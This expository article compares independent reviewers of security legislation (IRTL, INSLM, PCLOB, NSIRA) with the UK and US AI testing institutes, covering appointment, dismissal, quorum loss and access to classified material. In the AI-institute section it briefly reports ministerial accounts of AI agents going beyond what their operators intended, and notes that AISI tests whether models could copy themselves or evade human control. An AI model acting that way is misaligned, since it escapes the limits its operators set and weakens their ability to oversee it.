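# Independent statutory reviewers as a check on AI safety institutes and security agencies

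## What an independent reviewer does, and what AI evaluation bodies do

An independent reviewer is a person or small board from outside government who reads secret material about how the state uses its security powers and reports on it in public. The reviewer cannot order changes. Britain has had one for its terrorism laws since the 1980s, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL). Australia followed the British example with a 2010 statute that created the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM). Since 2023 the British and American governments have also set up state bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Like spy agencies, these bodies produce findings that ministers rely on, based on evidence that outsiders can check only in part.

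### What makes a review independent

David Anderson, a barrister who was Britain's independent reviewer from 2011 to 2017, defined the role in his 2014 paper *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*. A government picks someone from outside its ranks, gives that person unrestricted access to classified documents and the people who work with them, and promptly publishes the conclusions, welcome or not, to Parliament and the public as well as to ministers. Anderson thought each of these steps was ordinary by itself but the combination was radical. He knew of only two governments that accepted it, Britain's and presumably Australia's.

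A reviewer without access to secret material is in the position of an academic or a campaigning lawyer, who may reason well about a law but cannot say whether the secret facts justify it. A reviewer who lacks independence is one more official, and one who cannot publish is a private adviser whom a minister can ignore without consequence. When a reviewer has access, independence and the power to publish, a minister loses the easiest reply to a critic, which Anderson gave as "If you had seen what I have seen", because the reviewer has seen the same material. For the same reason, a reviewer's approval carries more weight than a minister's own assurance, which is probably a large part of why any government agrees to the arrangement.

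In Britain the reviewer works part-time, around three days a week according to the Home Office's advertisement for the post, *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026). The reviewer must report every year on the Terrorism Act 2000, the main statute, and may also examine all or part of five others, including the 2011 Act that lets the Home Secretary place restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal conviction. Reports go to the Home Secretary and then to Parliament. Parliament received the report on 2024 on 29 April 2026, sixteen months after that year ended, according to the Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026). Anderson read files and held interviews in a room at the Home Office about one day a week. He also watched port police at work in 15 airports, seaports and rail terminals, and talked to people ranging from intelligence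 chiefs to those the police had arrested.

The reviewer examines the law and how officials use it. Jonathan Hall, who was Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, warned on the reviewer's website that he could not investigate particular incidents for members of the public or provide redress. He could still examine a single case to show how a power works, as he did in a 2023 report on the police's use of port powers against one traveller, Ernest Moret, but such a report gives the traveller no remedy.

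### From the Birmingham bombings to Rupert Jones

In November 1974 bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which banned the Irish Republican Army, gave the police wide powers of arrest and detention, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain or from Northern Ireland. Because the Act was temporary, both Houses had to renew it, at first every six months and from 1976 every twelve. Anderson traces independent review to those renewals, in which Parliament repeatedly voted on powers while knowing little about how they were used. In March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, said he wanted an independent source to reassure and inform people who worried about civil liberties. That December the government commissioned Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to do this.

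Shackleton's terms of reference began "Accepting the continuing need for legislation against terrorism", so repeal was outside his remit. He had to judge how well the powers worked and how they affected people's liberties. In his report of August 1978, he found some powers much more valuable than others. The government accepted several of his proposals, including a seven-day cap on detention at ports and the publication of quarterly statistics, which Anderson thought crucial for every reviewer since. It refused to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse in Great Britain. Earl Jellicoe, who did a second one-off review in 1983, complained that Parliament still gave the renewal debates too little time.

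The standing arrangement dates from a House of Lords debate on 8 March 1984. Lord Henderson of Brompton, who sat with no party, wanted the new terrorism bill to create a commission of three Privy Counsellors, senior public figures who can receive secrets in confidence. Lord Wigoder supported him, arguing that statistics would never be enough because they would show how many people the police had held, but not why, in what conditions, or in what spirit officers were using the Act. The Home Office minister, Lord Elton, accepted the case for a yearly report but rejected the commission. He thought three members would resemble a tribunal, and that each extra reader of secret files might worry informers even if nothing leaked. He offered one person instead, "whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", since part of the evidence would stay unpublished. He also asked peers to accept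 a ministerial promise instead of a clause in the bill, so that the role could adapt.

Later writers have made that promise sound more generous than it was. In the official history on the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the reviewer was to see all relevant papers, including sensitive security information and ministerial correspondence. Anderson describes it in much the same way. But in Hansard (1984), the official record of the debate, Elton offered access to relevant papers "as necessary", and to ministerial correspondence only where it concerned complaints about the Act or ideas for improving it. When Wigoder asked whether the reviewer would have access to detainees, Elton declined to answer without notice. Thirty years later, Anderson wrote that successive reviewers had in practice received what they needed. The breadth of British access therefore owes more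 to custom than to anything a minister promised at the start.

Elton also expected the job to be small, with one concentrated spell of work a year that would produce a snapshot. In January 1985 he announced that Sir Cyril Philips had accepted the appointment (Hansard, 1985), and he hoped to have the first report the following month.

An office is statutory if an Act of a legislature creates or requires it, so that a minister alone cannot lawfully abolish it. Britain's annual reviews of terrorism legislation began in 1984 with no statutory basis, according to the University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018). The Terrorism Act 2000 then obliged the Home Secretary to lay a yearly report before Parliament. The reviewer's own role first became statutory in 2005, for control orders, which were restrictions that ministers imposed on terrorism suspects outside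 the criminal courts. An Act of 2006 now requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer. An Act of 2015 added further laws to the reviewer's remit and left the reviewer free to choose among most of them.

Britain has no single statute that sets out the reviewer's appointment, duties and powers. Australia does, and anyone who ignores a summons from its Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) or withholds a document can be imprisoned for up to six months. Anderson thought full statutory backing for the British reviewer was logical but not urgent, because a reviewer who was refused information could always tell Parliament or the press.

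According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, five people have held the post since 2001. The first, Lord Carlile, accepted the job on the morning of 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks in the United States. Hall, the fourth, served from May 2019 and in 2024 took on a second post, reviewing the laws against state threats such as espionage and foreign interference. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded him in both posts on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

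### How a reviewer differs from other overseers

Several other offices watch security agencies, and it is easy to confuse them. The practical difference lies in what each can do.

At the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), senior judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases, and inspectors check afterwards how the agencies used them. An IPCO judge can stop an operation, while the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL) can only criticise it in writing. But the IRTL is free to argue that the law is wrong, while the judge has to apply it as it stands.

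A US federal inspector general works inside one department or agency with a staff of auditors and investigators, looks for waste, abuse and broken rules, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. An inspector general can examine a single organisation in much more depth than a part-time barrister could, but is somewhat less detached from it.

Tribunals rule on individual complaints. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe an agency spied on them unlawfully, and it can quash a warrant or award compensation. But it has to wait for a complaint, and people who never learn of the surveillance do not complain. Anderson pointed out that a reviewer, unlike a court, is not confined to the cases that happen to come up or to the facts the parties chose to put in evidence.

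A parliamentary committee has democratic authority and a public platform, but usually no access to secret material. In 2012 the government wanted judges to be able to hear secret evidence in more civil cases, and it said that American agencies were growing nervous about sharing intelligence with Britain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights could not examine the intelligence behind that claim. In a passage that Anderson reproduces, the committee described itself as "wholly dependent in this respect on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation". Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does see classified material, but when Anderson wrote, its remit covered only the intelligence agencies, and much of terrorism law concerns police work.

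A regulator enforces binding rules, usually on companies, and can usually penalise those who break them. Many British regulators have a partial interest in AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates them.

The reviewer has weaker formal powers than these five overseers, but perhaps a wider question to answer. John Rowe, who reviewed the terrorism laws until 2001, expected his successors to assess how the new Act had worked and whether the country still needed it. Shackleton's terms of reference had ruled out the second question, and the other overseers do not ordinarily consider it.

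Real institutions do not fit the types neatly. Four of the bodies in the table are reviewers in Anderson's general sense, though the Canadian one also investigates complaints. The table includes IPCO for contrast.

| Body | Size | Subject | Powers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRTL (UK) | One part-time person, with advisers | Terrorism laws; the same person now reviews state threats laws | Access to secret material, largely by convention; recommendations only | Home Secretary, then Parliament |
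| INSLM (Australia) | One person | Counter-terrorism and national security laws | Can summon witnesses and demand documents, with prison for refusal; recommendations only | A minister, then Parliament |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, PCLOB (US) | Five seats | Federal counterterrorism programmes and their effect on privacy and liberty | Access to agency records by statute; recommendations only | President and Congress |
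| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, NSIRA (Canada) | Up to seven members, with staff | National security and intelligence work across the federal government | Access to nearly all records by statute; investigates complaints; recommendations only | Ministers and Parliament |
| IPCO (UK) | A commissioner, other judges and inspectors | Use of surveillance powers | Judges can refuse to approve a warrant; inspectors check its use | Prime Minister, then Parliament |

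The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed three members. Britain considered creating its own board around 2015 but never set one up.

### The state bodies that test AI models

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers could build powerful systems faster than anyone could make them safe, so the state first had to understand the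 systems, and rules would follow from what it learned. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Startups Magazine reported that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change in Munich, along with a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly produces evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. To test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, for example, testers can give it hacking tasks of increasing length and record the longest that it reliably completes. AISI also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether a model could copy itself or evade human control, and how AI might influence people's views. It tests leading models both before and after release, and it gives away some of its testing software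 so that outside researchers can build on it. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Britain's terrorism laws have one reviewer, who works three days a week.

In July 2026 the government divided the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments and moved AISI from there to the Cabinet Office, the central department that serves the prime minister. Most earlier descriptions of where AISI sits are therefore out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service. The same department now promotes AI inside government and houses the people who test it for danger.

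AISI's leaders also have close ties to ministers and the security agencies. AISI has named Adam Beaumont as its interim director. He was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Until the end of September 2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

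The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the department renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway (2026), in a critical opinion article titled *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. She objected that it presents itself as industry's main point of contact in government, which is an odd description for an independent examiner.

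All five agreements are voluntary, and so is AISI's access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the British situation in detail. The committee admired AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It added that goodwill does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of an incident, or action when the company and the institute disagree about a model's safety. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction.

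AI testing bodies are in a loosely similar position to the IRTL, whose access also rests largely on trust. But if that trust fails, the IRTL can complain to Parliament, which holds the government to account. A testing body that complains publicly about a developer risks losing the access it needs for the next test.

Ministers already rely on this evidence. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The figure came from AISI's tests. In the same statement he described a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of these incidents, and AISI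 had reported at least one of its own.

MPs can question AISI, and the committee did so in public on 13 October 2026, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then from the companies, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A hearing gives MPs answers but not the test records behind them. Some of those records contain what a company showed AISI in confidence, and a full account of how a model helped with an attack would be useful to attackers. Peers faced much the same difficulty with terrorism powers in 1984, when they could not read the facts that might have justified the law. The security agencies' own use of AI now raises this difficulty again and adds a second layer of secrecy.

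## Appointing, funding and removing a reviewer

In Britain the Home Secretary appoints the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL), decides whether to renew the appointment and supplies the office, even though the reviewer judges how the Home Secretary's own department uses its powers. This arrangement has worked better than might be expected, probably because a minister gains little from the approval of a reviewer whom nobody trusts. But it depends on ministers wanting a credible reviewer, and governments in the United States, Australia and Canada have at times emptied such offices or tried to close them.

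### Choosing the reviewer

In 2011 three Home Office officials whom David Anderson did not know visited the offices he shared with other barristers. They had told his clerks that the department wanted legal advice. In the conference room, by Anderson's account, they explained who they were and said that the Home Secretary wanted him as the next reviewer. He had no connection to her and no party affiliation. One of his clients, whose assets Britain had insisted on freezing, was accused of having once worked with Osama bin Laden. The officials knew this and did not seem to mind. Anderson gave up the client when he took the job, and later called the method of his appointment "intriguing, if indefensible".

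Judging by his reports, the officials seem to have chosen well. But nobody else could apply, and nobody outside the Home Office could find out whom the officials had passed over or why. A Home Secretary could have used the same method to appoint a docile reviewer.

In 2013 the government reclassified the post as a public appointment. A panel now runs an open competition and lists the candidates who are fit for the job, and ministers choose from that list. The panel can keep an unqualified friend of the minister off the list, but the minister can still pick the candidate who seems least likely to cause trouble.

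American law gives the legislature a larger role. The president nominates members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), and the Senate must confirm them. The president must also consult the leaders of Congress, as the privacy group EPIC noted in its 2025 call for new nominations. No more than three of the five members may come from one party. These rules make it hard for a president to fill the board with loyalists, but they also create several points at which a nomination can stall and leave a seat empty.

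### Terms and renewal

Anderson's first term lasted three years, to February 2014, and the government then gave him a second. Under the rules he described in 2014, the government alone decides whether to reappoint a reviewer, and nobody may serve for more than ten years. Lord Carlile, his predecessor, served for more than nine.

A renewable term lets a minister remove a reviewer discreetly, because the minister can let the term run out without dismissing anyone or giving a reason. The reviewer knows this and may soften a report that is due shortly before the decision on renewal. There is little evidence that this has happened in Britain, although a published report cannot show what its author left out. In his first three years, Anderson produced nine reports with 63 recommendations, some of which he fully expected the government to reject, and it still reappointed him.

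A single long term with no renewal would remove the reviewer's incentive to please the government in order to be reappointed. The drawbacks are that a government would be stuck for longer with a reviewer who turned out to be lazy or bad at the job, and that a successful barrister may not want to give up half a practice for eight or ten years. Very short terms are wasteful, because a reviewer who leaves after one three-year term may have spent a good part of it learning. Anderson was new to counter-terrorism law when he took the job, and he credited his adviser Clive Walker, a law professor at Leeds, for any impression he gave of historical or comparative knowledge.

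### Money and the reviewer's time

For most of his tenure Anderson had very little help. A junior Home Office official arranged his trips and meetings, and his clerks in chambers kept his diary. Walker sent him a fortnightly reading list and answered his questions without asking for payment. After the 2015 general election the government offered an extra £50,000. In *Shades of Independent Review*, an account of his second term, Anderson recalled spending it on promoting Walker to senior adviser and hiring two barristers part-time. The barristers did not get security clearance until 2016, so they contributed only to his last two reports.

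The same account lists what he did not get done. His last reports on terrorist asset-freezing and on the restrictions that ministers can place on suspects without a conviction came out in March 2015, and no more had followed when he wrote nearly three years later. No report had appeared on two powers that Parliament created in 2015, to remove passports and to control the return of British citizens from abroad.

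The main reason was that ministers kept asking him for other work. In his second term Anderson carried out five one-off reviews, each of which the government had commissioned to get out of a political conflict. One dealt with deportations to countries that had promised not to torture the deportee. The government asked for it in November 2013 and set narrow terms of reference without consulting him. Two large reports on surveillance powers then took priority. By the time he and Walker finished the deportation report in February 2017, Britain had stopped these deportations.

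Even without acting in bad faith, a government that controls a reviewer's small budget and can assign extra work has a good deal of influence over what the reviewer examines. The reviewer's freedom to choose which laws to examine is less useful when assigned work leaves no time for it.

### One person or a board

Walker thought a panel should do the job. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition government, or at least its Liberal Democrat half, agreed at first, and the government announced that it would replace the IRTL with a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board. By the time Parliament passed the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, ministers had dropped the plan to abolish the IRTL. Section 46 of the Act provided for a board that would work under the reviewer's direction and control.

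That board has never existed. Section 46 needed a further decision by ministers to take effect, and the Liberal Democrats left government at the May 2015 election. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, decided not to bring the section into force and offered the £50,000 instead. Anderson described the section as a dead letter that a later government could still use.

Anderson's preferred model was a single reviewer with adequate staff. If there was to be a board, he wanted it to answer to the reviewer rather than be a panel of equals. He thought the job needed one person strongly committed to all of it. A reviewer sometimes has to take a firm position at very short notice, for example in front of a parliamentary committee or a journalist, which is hard for a group. He also thought that strong candidates would find a seat on a panel less attractive, and that reports might become "the bland products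 of compromise".

These arguments are good on the quality of a report but weaker on workload, where Anderson's own backlog supports Walker, and they do not address what happens when the sole reviewer leaves. Max Hill, who succeeded Anderson in 2017, left in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service in England and Wales. The Home Office did not appoint Jonathan Hall until May 2019. Parliament passed the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act in February 2019, during this gap of about seven months. Members of Parliament therefore had no independent reviewer with access to the secret evidence to consult. The 2006 Act that requires the appointment sets no deadline for it.

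Anderson's model could meet this objection if one of the reviewer's advisers were a deputy with full clearance and legal authority to take over. A board of equals has more continuity in principle, since its members do not all leave at once, but that protection failed in the United States.

### How PCLOB lost its quorum

Formally, PCLOB's members have more secure tenure than a British reviewer. They serve staggered six-year terms, and a member whose term has expired may stay for up to a year if no successor has been appointed. The board needs a quorum of three to act.

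In January 2025 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had four members and one vacancy. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten and told them to resign within two days or be dismissed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a history of the lawsuit that followed. Both refused and lost their posts. Trump had nominated both in 2018. The White House also removed the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. All three held Democratic seats, and their removal left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, as Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reported.

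Franklin's departure alone would have made little difference, because her term was due to end that same week. Felten's term was ending too, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that he could have stayed on for a year under the board's rules. Felten, LeBlanc and Williams would have given the board three members, just enough for a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their complaint that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and so keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy and civil liberties. The dismissals did leave the board without a quorum, but the courts have not ruled on the motive.

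The president could also have shrunk the board more slowly, by nominating nobody and dismissing nobody. It would then have dropped to two members on 29 January 2026, when Felten's extra year would have ended.

Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explained that PCLOB could not conduct oversight business as a board without three members. Williams could not formally adopt findings or recommendations in the board's name and had no colleague to write a dissent. The work at risk included PCLOB's annual check on some of the American safeguards behind an agreement that lets companies transfer personal data between the European Union and the United States.

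### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May. The statute does not expressly protect members from dismissal, but Walton held that it does so by implication because Congress designed the board to be independent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* described PCLOB as a nonpartisan board of experts that analyses and reports on the government's counterterrorism work. The judge ordered the board to treat both men as if they had never left. LeBlanc could serve until January 2028 and Felten until January 2026 at the latest, and the president could remove them only for cause, such as misconduct.

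On 1 July, less than six weeks after the order, the federal appeals court in Washington suspended it while the government appealed. The three judges had to decide whether Congress had placed any limit on the president's power to remove members (D.C. Circuit, 2025), and they thought the government would probably win. According to the Clearinghouse, they reasoned that PCLOB members are principal officers, senior officials whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The president can normally remove such officers at will unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and PCLOB's statute did not. The judges added that forcing a president to work with officers he has removed does harm that a later ruling cannot repair. On 18 July the full court refused to reconsider the decision.

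Both sides then argued about what Congress had meant. The Justice Department thought it especially implausible that Congress had created a limit on removal when it rewrote the statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025) summarises a brief in which eleven members of Congress replied that the rewrite was meant to make the board independent. They noted that Congress had moved the board out of the White House's control and given it more duties towards Congress, and argued that letting a president dismiss members at will would undo those changes. The lawmakers are probably right about the purpose, but Congress could have settled the matter with one sentence in the Act and did not.

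In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a larger case about the same power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

### Trump v. Slaughter

The larger case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving the cause the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the dismissal was lawful. The ruling overturned Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 precedent that allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described the ruling as a major expansion of the president's control over bodies that had once acted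 as a check on him.

Whether Congress can protect a reviewer from removal depends on how far the ruling reaches. *The End of the Independent Agency*, by the law firm Sidley, says Congress may no longer protect the heads of agencies "exercising executive power". *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the ruling more broadly, as covering members of "so-called independent executive agencies" in general. PCLOB sits inside the executive branch, so on the broad reading Congress cannot protect its members. On the narrow reading it might be able to, because PCLOB can only read files, ask questions and publish, whereas the FTC can investigate a company and take it to court. A body that cannot order anyone to do anything is arguably not exercising executive power.

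The government's case for removal is stronger than its critics usually admit. The Constitution gives the executive power to one elected person. If the president cannot remove officials who hold some of that power, voters who dislike what those officials do cannot hold anyone accountable. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", since it exercises that power. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* welcomed the ruling as a step towards restoring constitutional limits at a time when federal agencies have more power than ever. A version of the argument applies to reviewers. PCLOB's members read some of the most sensitive files in government, and the president, who is responsible for keeping those files safe, has a reasonable interest in who reads them.

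But the argument from accountability is much weaker when the official only writes reports. A president can ignore all of PCLOB's recommendations and still decide every policy. An unwelcome report does him no harm beyond some public embarrassment, and causing that is a large part of a reviewer's job. If the rule allowed dismissal only for cause, a president could still remove a member who leaked secrets.

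On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court voted five to four to keep removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which it regarded as unique in American history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in Slaughter, thought the two rulings conflicted and called the result "a half-baked theory of executive power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The exception is unlikely to help PCLOB, because it rests on a long tradition of independent central banking and Congress first created the privacy board in 2004.

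The next day the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employees' appeals against disciplinary action (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). This left in place the lower court's decision upholding her dismissal. That is a poor sign for LeBlanc and Felten, although their board, unlike hers, did not decide cases.

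Their appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court on 13 November to protect the board. Four days later, a panel of the same court weighed the removal of members from two obscure government boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The timing suggests that PCLOB was one of them.

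Even a complete victory would no longer restore the board's three-member quorum, because Felten's last possible day in office passed in January 2026. LeBlanc could return and join Williams, but the board would then have only two members.

### A board with one member

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, PCLOB adopted a policy for periods without one. In a talk soon after the dismissals, Williams explained that the policy allowed the staff of lawyers, analysts and technologists to continue their projects and the board to publish their reports "as long as one member remains". She said this left the board in a stronger position than in any earlier period without a quorum.

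The staff have continued to publish, and in April 2026 they issued a report on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The report largely supported the programme and came out just before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported the reactions. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that it was "not a real PCLOB report, it's a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden objected that the only remaining member, Beth Williams, was a former Trump appointee. She had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. A spokesperson for the board answered that it was producing professional staff reports under rules that a full board had adopted.

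Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702. The board's news page, PCLOB's *Events and Press*, lists it next to the staff report. A member of a full board could have published a similar article, but colleagues who disagreed could have replied with the same official standing. The staff can evidently still criticise an agency, since a later report found that the FBI's method for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity and did little to direct its resources. But an outsider cannot tell which projects a full board would have started or which conclusions it would have changed.

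In late 2026 Williams was still the only member named on the news page. In July she had met the European Union's justice commissioner to discuss PCLOB's continuing role in the data agreement.

The policy that keeps the staff working also makes it harder to see that a board without a quorum is broken, which would be obvious if it stopped issuing reports. A president can remove the members he dislikes and keep the one he prefers, and the office still appears to function because it keeps issuing reports under the same name.

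### Vacancies and abolition

Neglect by presidents of both parties had stopped PCLOB from acting well before anyone dismissed a member. Disagreement between the parties had held up nominations under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The Record noted in January 2025 that the board had already spent several years in all without a quorum. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported on one of those periods, citing emails that showed the board, which had about eight staff, had been preparing for the loss since at least December 2016. Trump told Fox News at the time that he had left hundreds of government posts empty because they were "unnecessary to have".

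In March 2014 Tony Abbott's government in Australia introduced a bill to abolish the office of Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) by repealing the Act that created it, as part of a drive to cut red tape. The government argued that other oversight bodies already did the same work. The first monitor, Bret Walker, finished his term in April, and the government named no successor. It dropped the bill in July, while preparing new national security laws, but left the post empty until December, when Roger Gyles became acting monitor. Parliament passed two major security laws in October, while the post was vacant.

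In 2012 Canada's government abolished the Inspector General of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, who checked on the minister's behalf whether the spy agency obeyed the law and ministerial instructions. The office reported to the minister and not to the public, so it was closer to an internal auditor than to an independent reviewer. The abolition was part of a long budget bill and attracted less debate than it would have as a separate bill. The government gave some of the office's duties to the outside committee that reviewed the agency at the time, but the minister lost an internal source of early warnings. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced that committee in 2019.

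### What each safeguard would have prevented

If PCLOB's statute had allowed removal only for cause, the main reason the appeals court gave for suspending Walton's order would not have applied, and the board might have kept its quorum through 2025. After Slaughter, such a clause may be invalid in the United States, at least for any body that exercises executive power. Britain and Australia have no comparable constitutional rule. The Australian Act already limits dismissal to grounds such as misbehaviour and incapacity, and a British statute could do the same.

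A rule that members stay until their successors take office, with no one-year limit, would have prevented the loss of quorum that was coming in January 2026 anyway, and probably some of the earlier ones. It would also remove the incentive not to nominate anyone, but it would not stop a president from dismissing members.

Where there is only one reviewer, the law can limit vacancies by providing for a deputy who takes over automatically or by setting a deadline for filling the post. Either would have shortened the British vacancy of 2018–19. In Australia, a deputy could have reported on the new security laws of October 2014, regardless of the government's plans for the office.

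The British board of 2015 was never set up because Parliament let ministers choose when section 46 would begin, and they never chose a date. If the Act had set the date, Theresa May would have had to ask Parliament to repeal the section if she did not want the board. A budget that Parliament votes separately from the Home Office's, and a right to decline extra assignments, would have reduced Anderson's backlog. Open competition would have helped little in any of these cases, because none of the problems came from a badly chosen reviewer. A non-renewable term would also have helped little, because the governments did not need to threaten anyone's renewal.

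A statutory basis makes a reviewer harder to abolish. In Australia, the Abbott government could leave the reviewer's post vacant on its own, but it needed Parliament to abolish it, and the politics of terrorism changed in the months this took. A statute gives less protection against a government with a secure majority, which can repeal it within a larger bill that few members will vote against, as happened in Canada.

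Protecting a reviewer from dismissal in the United States may require putting the office under Congress instead of the president. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office and serves a single fifteen-year term. The president could not dismiss a security reviewer who served on the same terms, but the agencies would have a new reason to withhold secret files, since they would be handing them to another branch of government.

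## Getting access to secret material

Job security is of little use to a reviewer if the agencies can choose what the reviewer reads. The reviewer needs security clearance, a secure place to read, the documents, and the chance to question the people responsible for them. An agency can delay each of these without formally refusing anything. Australia, Canada and the United States have put much of this access into law, while Britain still relies mostly on custom.

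### Clearance and a secure room

The highest level of clearance that British officials routinely hold is developed vetting, an investigation into a person's finances, relationships and past. Anderson put the wait at about six months, or four if the government expedites it. A reviewer who applied on the first day of a three-year term would wait a sixth of the term for clearance. In 2016, Anderson had to finish a review of bulk surveillance powers in time for a stage of a bill in the House of Lords, so he could recruit only people who already had clearance. Many of them have presumably worked for or alongside the agencies, which makes it harder to assemble a team of outsiders. A government could avoid most of the problem by vetting the reviewer before the term starts and keeping a few advisers permanently cleared.

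The agencies under review may also take part in vetting their reviewers. The statute of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) requires agencies to help the board's members and staff get clearance quickly, but only "to the extent possible under existing procedures and requirements", and it sets no deadline.

Once cleared, the reviewer needs an approved place to read secret material. The British reviewer's room at the Home Office is also used to store it, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *About me* page. Anderson found that working there led to useful informal conversations with civil servants. The drawback is that the reviewer's secret papers are kept on the premises of the department under review.

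Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) must agree with the head of each agency on how to protect its classified documents, and must return them as soon as possible after examining them. The monitor therefore cannot keep an archive of them, and a successor who wants to check an old finding has to ask the agency for the documents again.

### The right to documents and answers

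Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the main statute for Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (IRTL), gives the reviewer no right to see documents or interview people. Anderson described the reviewer's authority as "anchored largely in trust and convention". On that basis he read secret files from the civil service, the police and the intelligence agencies, and sat in on meetings where officials discussed restrictions on suspects, bans on organisations and asset freezes. MI5, the domestic security service, briefed him regularly in Northern Ireland, and he could question the government's terrorism analysts about their threat assessments.

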